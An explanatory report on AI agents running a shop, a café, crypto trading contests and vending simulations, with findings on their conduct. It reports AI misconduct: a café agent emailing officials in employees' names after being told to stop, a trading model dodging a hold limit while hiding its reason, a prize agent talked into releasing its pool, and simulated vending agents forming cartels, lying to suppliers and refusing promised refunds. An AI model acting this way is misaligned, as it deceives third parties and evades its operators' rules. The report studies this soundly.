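In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it would open Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to other people. Pion lets owners hand a company over to agents that have email, a phone, a browser and access to banking. Andon Labs says this will allow many more experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could run itself. At the time of the announcement, Pion was a research preview with a waiting list.

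More businesses would add to the evidence from a single shop, provided that their owners publish losses as openly as Andon Labs does, which many won't want to do. They may also have no one like the staff member who told Luna to read its handbook. Andon Labs' shop still loses money even with employees watching it, and a florist who signs up for Pion might be hoping to avoid that supervision.

Barmann had already written in August that Andon Market had no clear purpose except as marketing for the start-up. That suspicion is more reasonable now that Andon Labs has a product, Pion, to market. But the shop is an odd advertisement for Pion, because anyone who walks in can see on the wall how much money the shop has lost.

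### 120 eggs and no stove

The café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details for itself. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and obtained permits for outdoor seating. People made the coffee and took instructions from Mona on Slack.

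Mona's purchases were stranger than Luna's candles. In the first week of stocking, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026). It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the Hall of Shame. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes Grzelczak's remark about Mona to the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit".

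On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blamed the limited context window. Once an old order has dropped out of it, Mona can't take that order into account. That explains the repeated orders and missing bread, but not the eggs, which were a mistake the first time. To avoid that mistake, Mona had to consider what equipment the kitchen had and how it would affect eggs.

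The two faults need different remedies. A stock list that the software updates with every delivery would show Mona that it already had thousands of napkins, much as Anthropic's inventory system showed Claudius what each item had cost. For the eggs, someone who knows the kitchen needs to check the order. A barista could have read each week's order in a minute or two and crossed out the eggs.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. Grzelczak found the first Mona relaxed and slow to answer, while the new one counted stock down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a particular table. When Nextgov/FCW's columnist visited, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too.

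The new Mona also took a booking for a 150-person event and didn't tell the staff. It scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Luna's appointment with AT&T was a milder case of the same mistake. Both agents could schedule things in seconds, but neither seemed to account for the people who would have to be there.

Mona listened to objections. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. When he pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before they sold, it agreed to stop. These were sensible decisions, and they suggest that the café's staff prevented many losses that the Hall of Shame doesn't show.

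### Emails in other people's names

Mona applied to the police for a permit and included a sketch it had made up. Officials use such sketches to judge whether there is room for tables and for people walking past, so a made-up one is worse than none. Mona may not have meant to deceive anyone, since the form called for a sketch and a language model can produce one as easily as it produces text.

The emails about the alcohol licence are harder to excuse. Mona wrote to the licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. Someone told it to stop, but it did so again using a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This put the employees' reputations at risk as well as the café's, because officials with questions would have contacted people who hadn't written the emails.

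Luna left job applicants with a false assumption by staying silent. Mona went further and created one, and it had written down the advantage it expected to gain. Andon Labs had reported that its vending machine agents mostly invented things to please customers. Mona misled people who were not customers and had not asked it for anything, because it wanted its paperwork processed.

Mona might have openly defied the instruction on its second attempt. It might also have read the instruction as a ban on using one particular person's name, or the instruction might have dropped out of the context window along with the record of the napkins. The repeat under a new name fits the narrow reading best but doesn't rule out the others. Andon Labs could find out by checking whether the instruction was still in the text the scaffold sent to Mona before the second email.

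Whichever explanation is right, telling Mona to stop was not enough. The email software could have added a fixed line to every message, saying that an AI wrote it on behalf of Andon Café and giving the name and telephone number of a person who had agreed to answer questions. It could also have held back any message that Mona signed with an employee's name. These measures would have worked even if Mona had forgotten the instruction. Officials would also have known they were dealing with an AI and could have decided how much time to give its application, a question on which Willison and the operators of such experiments disagree.

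### The café's losses

In May the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS, that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. If the sales went back into the same account, Mona had spent about $22,000. Much of the cash went on one-time set-up costs, though the story gives no breakdown. The hope was that the café's finances would stabilize and it would begin to make money.

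Mona's odd orders are unlikely to be why the café was short of money. Landymore describes Mona as spending more than three quarters of its budget on needless supplies, but this is unfair if much of the money went on setting up. Napkins, gloves and eggs are cheap, and everything the reports list from the Hall of Shame could hardly have cost more than a small part of $16,000.

When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, the set-up was over and the café was still losing money. A screen on the wall showed that its balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March to 18,486, a loss of 93.8%. The café had lost 715 kronor that morning. At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks.

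The starting sum on the screen is about $7,000 higher than the one in the May story. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or the two reports may count the budget differently. Either way, the café lasted longer than the sum on the screen. It was still open in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Unless trade improved a great deal over the summer and then collapsed, Andon Labs must have been paying to keep it open.

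PYMNTS's headline about business booming is therefore hard to reconcile with the accounts, though it may reflect the busy first weeks, when sales averaged roughly $240 a day. Ten purchases a day at $10 each would bring in $100, which would not cover a barista's pay for a full day, so the café would lose money even if the AI were free. Customers had come partly because they found an AI-run café amusing, which is a reason to visit only once. Luna had already written in its post that people who come for the novelty will return only if the quality is good.

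The change of model makes the decline harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 took over when the café's novelty was fading and its budget was almost gone, so lower sales under it would not show that it was the worse manager. Andon Labs would learn more by alternating the two models every few weeks, though the staff might dislike such frequent changes of manager.

### Who employs the staff

Andon Labs is the legal employer of the people who work for its agents Luna and Mona. It guarantees the San Francisco workers' pay and says they have full legal protection. When it launched the shop, the company wrote that "no one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone" and added that this was true "for now."

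This protects them in two ways. The staff's wages don't depend on the agent's balance, so the baristas would still have been owed their pay in June if Mona had spent its last 18,486 kronor. And an agent's decision to fire somebody has no legal effect until a person at Andon Labs acts on it. The August review was therefore a real approval gate, on a decision that matters far more to the employee than any purchase does to the company.

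The protection doesn't cover everything a manager does. Luna still set the hours, watched the cameras and wrote the rules about phones, and Mona could bring the staff in before dawn for a delivery. The review of dismissals also depends on complete records. Whoever reviewed Luna's recommendation had a formal list of only six of the 17 late arrivals and had to find the rest elsewhere. The full record made this employee look worse, but another employee's missing entries might have excused them.

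Guaranteed pay makes the pilots less realistic, since an ordinary owner who ran out of money might cut hours or pay late. But it would be wrong to drop the guarantee for a better experiment, because people who apply for a job at a café are looking for work, even if the advertisement mentions an AI in its first line.

### Obligations that outlast the cash

When a vending agent makes a bad purchase, its operator loses the price of the goods and can stop there. A shop or café also takes on commitments that continue after the money runs out. The lease on Andon Market costs $270,000 over three years at the reported rent, or 2.7 times Luna's budget. If it began around April, about $230,000 of rent remained when the screens showed $60,000 in September. Andon Labs might find another tenant or negotiate a way out, but closing the shop would not by itself end the payments.

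The founders signed that lease themselves, before Luna had sold anything. They could decide in advance whether the company could afford it, and nobody could increase it by tricking Luna. Luna's own commitments are smaller and more scattered. It has agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment, so each artist owns a piece until it sells and then receives a share of the price. This costs Luna nothing at first, but the shop must look after the work, record who owns each piece, and pay the right person months later. Luna lost its own handbook, so it could easily lose those records too.

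Mona arranged the café's electricity itself. If such a contract ran for three years at 1,500 kronor a month, it would commit the café to 54,000 kronor, almost three times what the screen showed in June, but the balance wouldn't change on the day Mona agreed to it. A spending cap would not cover this, so a limit on an agent's budget has to include commitments as well as payments. The booking for 150 guests was also a commitment, and the café would have had to honour it with staff who didn't know about it and most of the menu unavailable.

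The shop's obligation is much larger than the café's, but people chose to take it on, while an agent with a poor memory took on several of the café's. An operator can't see either kind in the balance on the wall. The screens would be more useful if they subtracted the rent, wages and contracts already promised. Andon Market's balance would then have been far below zero from the day it opened.

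## Agents given trading accounts, prize money and personal budgets

Outsiders can only estimate what Luna and Mona lost, because the balances on their walls left out some of the costs. A trading account is easier to judge because it has no staff or lease, and its balance reflects a bad decision within minutes. In October 2025 Nof1, an American AI research company, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena.

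### Trading with leverage

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin such as bitcoin and never expire. Traders take a long position if they expect the price to rise and a short position if they expect it to fall. Most use leverage, which means they put up only part of the position's value.

A trader who puts up $1,000 at ten times leverage holds a $10,000 position. A 4% rise in the price earns $400, or 40% of the trader's own money, and a 4% fall loses as much. A 10% fall would wipe out the whole $1,000, so the exchange closes the position shortly before then. At twenty times leverage, a 5% fall would wipe it out. Fees grow too, because the exchange charges them on the full position. At a fee of 0.05%, opening and closing the $10,000 position costs $10, or 1% of the trader's money, even if the price hasn't moved.

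Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the company allowed leverage because the exchange, Hyperliquid, mainly exists for leveraged trading. Leverage also produces results faster and tests how well a model manages risk. Nof1 capped it at twenty times.

Every two or three minutes, the scaffold sent each model the latest prices, some standard technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. All six models had the same instructions and the goal of making as much profit as possible. A model could open a position in any of six coins, hold it or close it. For each new position, it had to give its confidence, from 0 to 1, and an exit plan that included a profit target and a stop-loss, a price at which a losing position closes automatically.

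On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account. It put up roughly $3,350 at twenty times leverage to take a $67,000 long position in bitcoin. It set a stop-loss 1.5% below the purchase price and would have lost about $1,030, a tenth of its account, if the price had fallen that far. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the scaffold prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and each time Claude kept the position. Bitcoin then reached the profit target and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

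This looks like more discipline than Luna showed with its forgotten staff handbook, but the trading scaffold made it easier by including Claude's exit plan in every call. Nof1 also chose this example, and a trader has less reason to abandon a plan that is making money.

### The first season

The season ended on 3 November after 17 days, with two of the six models in profit. Reports differ on how much the others lost. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the contest, gives each model's return. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared.

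| Model | Return reported by Sina | Balance this implies | Balance reported by ForkLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.30% | $5,470 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 | $4,126 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, which agrees with Sina's figure. Together, the six models lost about $16,800 of their $60,000 on one set of figures and $17,700 on the other, so the choice of figures makes little difference to the total.

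Qwen made 43 trades and DeepSeek 41, while Gemini made 238. The two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, lost money on most of their trades, but a few large gains outweighed many small losses. *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (Liana, 2025) reports that 13 of Qwen's trades (30.2%) and 10 of DeepSeek's (24.4%) were profitable.

Gemini's frequent trading was expensive. ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* reports that it had paid $908 in fees on 105 trades by 23 October. Aurpay's *Chinese AI Wins Trading Contest* puts Gemini's fees for the season at over 13% of its capital, or at least $1,300. If Gemini lost about $5,700, fees account for roughly a quarter of the loss and bad trades for the rest. Nof1 gave the models no news, so Aurpay can't be right that Gemini was also reacting to every headline.

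### Skill or luck

After nine days, DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. If Nof1 had ended the competition then, DeepSeek would have won with a 120% return. A week later, DeepSeek had lost more than half of that balance and Qwen was ahead.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by late October. The contest had six contestants, and if six independent random traders each had a 10% chance of doing that well, at least one would do so 47% of the time. Ross found that the final results also looked no better than random trading.

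A short contest can't reveal modest skill, because luck has a much larger effect. Suppose a model's skill earns it an average of 1% a day, but its leveraged account typically moves 10% a day up or down by chance. Over 17 days, skill adds about 17%. Random daily moves partly cancel out, so the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of days, but it would typically still shift the result by about 41%. The model would have to trade for 400 days before the effect of skill was twice the typical effect of luck.

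Nof1 acknowledged these limits before the season ended and said that in its trial runs the rankings had changed from one run to the next. The contest also did not compare the models with simply buying and holding bitcoin. Running each model in many separate accounts would have helped only partly, because all the accounts would have faced the same 17 days of prices.

### How much the models risked

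The contest is better evidence of how the models traded than of how well they traded, because each model made thousands of decisions and Nof1 had seen many of the same habits in its trials. Under identical instructions, Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. It also set its stop-losses and targets closest to the purchase price. Claude almost never took a short position.

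A stop-loss limits a trader's loss to the planned amount only if the position closes at the stop price. A trader with a $60,000 position and a stop-loss 1% away plans to lose at most $600, the same as a trader with a $20,000 position and a stop-loss 3% away. But if the price drops 5% before either position can close, the first trader loses $3,000 and the second loses $1,000. An operator should therefore limit the size of an agent's positions as well as its planned losses.

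Nof1 had told the models to make fewer, larger trades and to size each one by their confidence, because in early trials they kept taking tiny profits that fees wiped out. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. These scores seemed unrelated to how well the models traded, so sizing trades by confidence mostly gives more money to whichever model reports the most confidence.

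In the trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely than the other models to override its exit plan and close positions early. In another test, Nof1 barred a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about this limit. The model then used a different command to announce a trading plan and went back to holding. The explanation it gave with that command left out the real reason. Nof1 describes this behavior as obeying the letter of the rule but not its intent.

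Small changes in wording also affected the models' behavior. When the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, the models sometimes became indecisive. Several read a list of prices in the wrong order even though a note explained the order. An operator who rewrites an agent's instructions may therefore need to retest the agent before relying on its earlier trading record.

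### Later contests

Nof1 ran a larger contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that followed the prices of American technology stocks. Each model had $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest, so the eight models had $320,000 in total. One version had no special conditions, one imposed strict stop-losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one loosened the limits on leverage.

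The models lost about a third of the money, roughly $107,000, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit (ThinkAdvisor 2026, republishing a Bloomberg story). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in the version that displayed rivals' results. It gained 12.11% across all four versions, so its other three accounts gained less than 5% on average. Judging it by its best account alone would greatly overestimate its performance.

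Qwen won the first season with two or three trades a day, but in one version of the second it made 1,418 trades, or about 100 a day. An operator who had chosen Qwen because it traded rarely would have paid a lot in fees. Azhang said that Claude still favored long positions and Qwen still used high leverage, so some habits did carry over to the new market.

Much larger trials also found no sign that agents can predict prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. In a later group of agents on Hyperliquid, 41% of completed trades made money, compared with 50% for similar retail traders. The group was also unprofitable overall, which matters because a lower share of profitable trades doesn't by itself show that the agents were worse. Qwen won the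 first season with 30%. Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 real situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

Newer models may do better. Nof1 plans a second full season in which models can search the web and think for longer, but it had not started by late November 2026. Azhang says that handing a language model money and leaving it to trade is "not a thing yet", and that models need sophisticated software around them to have a chance. Nof1 has a commercial interest here, because it is building a system for retail traders to create their own agents.

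### Freysa's prize pool

The trading agents could lose money through bad judgement, but nobody could talk to them. A year earlier, an agent called Freysa controlled a pool of cryptocurrency in a public game and had instructions never to transfer any of it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the money would win the whole pool.

The game opened on 22 November 2024. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of the fee for each failed message went into the pool, so the prize grew with every attempt. The fee rose from about $10 to $444.36 by the end, a figure Willison gives in *0xfreysa/agent*. Freysa's instructions and source code were public. If people stopped sending messages, a timer would run out, and the last sender would get 10% of the pool while all the players shared the rest.

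The AI agent Freysa refused 481 times to release its prize money, but the next message persuaded it to release all of it, about $47,000. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 people took part. This was the first of Freysa's challenges, and its success rate is weak evidence about today's models, which are two years newer.

Freysa refused 99.8% of the messages but still lost the whole pool, because a single mistake was enough. An error rate of one in 500 conversations is good if each mistake gives away a bag of crisps, but disastrous if each mistake can empty the account. Although it would have ruined the game, a limit in the transfer software, such as 1% of the pool per day, would have reduced the loss to about $470.

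The rising fee discouraged casual attempts, but even at $444 a message, the $47,000 prize made trying worthwhile for anyone who thought they had at least a 1% chance of winning. Most players were probably too optimistic, since only one message in 482 worked. But one success was enough to win the prize, and people who try to trick an ordinary business agent usually pay nothing per message.

Most of the prize came from the other players. If the fee rose at a steady rate, they paid about $55,000 in total, of which roughly $39,000 went into the pool. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the payout as harm to property. This seems wrong, because the players had paid for a chance to trigger the payout.

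### Agents that trade for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again.

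Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees did not know which until they had rated the results. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

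In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one mixed market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. The average price differences could overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising deals.

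Employees seemed not to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That sample is too small to settle much, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. But someone whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 normally can't find out that a better agent would have got $65.

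Telling an agent to bargain hard had no reliable effect on its prices. Anthropic tested this again in *Project Swap* (2026), a market where employees' agents traded books, and ran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. It also found that the model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. The agents' main weakness in this market was that they knew little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

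The same weakness may explain why an agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. He could have quickly stopped the purchase if the agent had asked him first. Anthropic deliberately didn't have agents ask their owners before each purchase, and says people should not deploy agents this way in the real world.

### Whose money was at risk

Nof1 put up the money in Alpha Arena, $60,000 in the first season and $320,000 in the second, and could have lost all of it. The people who traded against its models had chosen to trade in a risky market. Users put their own money into the agents that Barton and colleagues studied, so they bore the losses themselves.

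Freysa's players also risked their own money, but each decided before every message whether to pay the fee, and they could lose only the fees they had already paid. Nof1 let its models set how much of each account to risk, so the only firm limit on losses was the size of the account.

In Project Deal, Anthropic supplied the budgets, and the agents could spend at most $6,900 between them. The employees also faced a less obvious risk, because the $100 limit applied to what an agent bought but not to the value of what it sold. An agent that sold a $300 bicycle for $30 would have stayed within its budget and even added to it. The employees had named prices in their interviews, but these were only instructions to the agents, and Anthropic describes no software check that would have blocked a sale below those prices.

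## Did the agents show restraint?

In Project Deal, only an instruction stopped an agent from selling its owner's bicycle too cheaply. Instructions protect an operator's money only if the agent follows them even when it could gain by breaking them. The pilots offer few examples of this kind of restraint, because their agents rarely had both a reason to break a limit and the ability to do so.

### Refusals, shortcuts and missed sales

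The AI Village agents came closest to showing restraint. When Binksmith banned emails to strangers, they stopped sending them, even though they still had working accounts and a goal that rewarded more acts of kindness. But they moved straight on to making unrequested contributions on GitHub, so they followed only the letter of the ban, and the exercise was nearly over anyway. The Village's Claude agents also refused to tick "I am not a robot" boxes, although ticking them would have helped the campaign.

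In most of the other refusals, the agent was either unable or not tempted to do what it refused to do. Claudius refused to sell methamphetamine, but it had no way of getting any. Freysa had no reason of its own to give its prize money away, so its refusals show how well it resisted manipulation rather than how much restraint it had. An agent that is very hard to trick could still cheat a supplier on its own initiative.

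Some agents broke rules that were in their way. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a different command to get around Nof1's limit on holding a position, and Mona signed a second employee's name after being told to stop impersonating staff. Neither agent stood to gain much. There is little reason to expect that an agent that breaks a rule to get a quicker reply from a licensing office would follow one that prevented a large sale.

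Claudius didn't pursue the profit when it passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. This broke no rule, but it wasn't restraint either, because Claudius wasn't resisting a temptation. An operator who took it as a sign of a safe, unambitious agent would be relying on a weakness that the next model might not have.

### Growth without resistance

In 2025, Andon Labs looked for power-seeking in the agents running its seven vending machines. According to its August safety report, they sought power only as far as growing a business normally requires. They often tried to enter new markets and win more customers. Andon Labs saw no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers, and none refused maintenance or shutdown.

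The agents' language was less restrained than their actions. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, one agent promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month in revenue. The chief executive agent replied that this meant "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Andon Labs considered such talk the only concerning sign of power-seeking and found no actions to match it.

The finding about shutdown is only partly reassuring, because resisting would have been difficult and mostly pointless. Andon Labs ran the software, so an agent that wanted to keep running could do little except argue. The agents were also making no meaningful profit for a shutdown to interrupt. Backlund did threaten one of them with shutdown over its imaginary Amazon script, but the report describes no case where an agent knew a shutdown was coming, had something to lose from it and could prevent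 it. Andon Labs could have created such a case by giving an agent a full order book, a maintenance appointment that would make it lose those orders, and a calendar it could edit.

### A year of simulated vending

Agents face much more temptation in the simulations. Petersson (2025) introduced the original *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents stay coherent over long periods. A model had to stock a vending machine, set prices and pay a daily fee. Every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. These failures did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, which counts against Backlund's later explanation of them. The paper also gives a safety reason for the test, which is that a dangerous AI would need to acquire capital in many hypothetical scenarios.

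Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

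In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each is scored alone. This makes price-fixing attractive. Suppose two agents buy cola at $1 a can and undercut each other until the price is $1.20. If each sells 50 cans a day, each makes $10. If they agree to charge $2.50 and sales fall to 30 cans each, each makes $45. Either could then make $84 by secretly dropping its price to $2.40 and taking all 60 sales.

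Competitors cannot legally agree to fix prices in the United States, where the simulated machines are located, but Vending-Bench has few explicit rules against misconduct. It mostly tests whether a model obeys the law and acts honestly without being reminded. That differs slightly from staying within a limit set by its operator, though an operator would want both.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did to win

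In February 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, and told it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. It finished with an average of $8,018, beating Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478.

Opus 4.6 achieved its result partly by cheating. In the Arena, it recruited its rivals into a price cartel, which set bottled water at $3, according to Futurism. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers. When one competitor ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them.

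The markups are the least troubling of these. A shop can legally charge a desperate competitor a high price, and the competitor can refuse. The cartel and the false promises of exclusivity are more troubling, because a human manager who did the same could expect lawsuits or even prosecution.

Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. The refund was only about 0.04% of the model's average final balance, so the decision suggests that Opus 4.6 gave very little weight to keeping its word. The episode also shows that honesty can be tested with small sums.

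### The newer models

Later models have made much more money, and their conduct varies widely. The table gives average balances from Vending-Bench 2 and conduct that Andon Labs found in those runs or in the Arena. Most of this comes from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
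| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers and organised a cartel |
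| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers and never accepted collusion |

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This definition probably misses some lies, so "never lied" means that Andon Labs found no statements that met it.

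The lies that meet that standard were often profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can. In another run, it cut the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented them as an old distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, so the dishonesty would continue after the original reasoning had dropped out of its context window.

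TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and then moved to a similar form of coordination. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals. It still did not win the July round of the Arena, where TechFeed reports that it made about $7,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400.

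Google's Gemini 4 Carbon currently leads with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks a skilled human could make about four times as much.

### Harmless, or just bad at business?

The contrast between Claudius and Opus 4.6 suggests that the early agents may have looked harmless only because they were too incompetent to do anything worse. If so, their good record would disappear as models improved.

This is partly true. Organising a cartel takes planning and a good memory, and an agent that forgets its own ban on discount codes within days would struggle to enforce an agreement with three competitors. The early shops also had fewer opportunities to misbehave. Claudius had no rival machines to collude with and, at first, no real wholesalers to deceive.

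A model needs no business skill to lie about a competing quote. The vending agents of 2025 could already forge an order confirmation and invent a safety inspection, but they deceived mostly to please customers and hardly ever to make money. They therefore lacked the drive for profit more than the ability to deceive.

At least one of the earlier models also turned down a profitable scheme that it understood. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran Claudius in the later part of Anthropic's second phase, faced possible collusion in the simulation and wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its stated reason may not be what determined its choice, but it had noticed the gain and declined it, which is better evidence of restraint than anything Claudius did in the shop.

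Skill alone doesn't seem to explain misconduct. In the table, the models with the highest and lowest balances have the cleanest records. Results for two Claude models from spring 2026, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, also suggest this. Both made less than the older Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found no lies by Opus 4.8, though it fixed prices, while Fable 5 lied to suppliers and was the only model to start cartels in its Arena games. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten, so those runs alone don't establish which colludes more.

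Opus 4.8 wrote honest emails but was bad at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. But honesty doesn't have to reduce profits, since GPT-6 Astra made almost twice as much as Opus 4.6 without lying.

An agent can also stay out of trouble by doing very little. In a test that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three models each start five real businesses and gave each business $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money over 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that did so well in the simulation, had the smallest average loss, at $89 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* includes a business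 selling same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503, and another, Exhibit Volume, that made no sales and lost $18.

The rules of that test banned cold outreach, meaning unsolicited messages to possible customers. An agent with an email account and no customers has a good reason to break that rule, but an agent that barely tries to sell anything can follow it without effort. Astra's record in the simulation is therefore better evidence about its restraint than its first place with real money, because in the simulation it worked hard for profit and still told suppliers the truth.

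### Wording, make-believe and training

Opus 4.6 could have read its instruction to "do whatever it takes" as permission to cheat. Anthropic asked Claudius only to generate profits, so the two agents had different instructions as well as different abilities. The Arena could also add pressure. A summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, quotes instructions that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, which gave them a reason to cheat besides money.

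The wording of an agent's instructions may well affect how much it cheats, but it can't explain why models differ under the same instructions. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had the same task and only one of them lied. Strong wording also isn't enough to make an agent ruthless. Seymour Cash was told to put profit first and still approved most requests for leniency. Operators will write careless instructions, and a store manager whose boss says "whatever it takes" doesn't normally conclude that fraud is fine. Andon Labs could measure the effect of wording by rerunning Opus 4.6 with Claudius's milder instructions.

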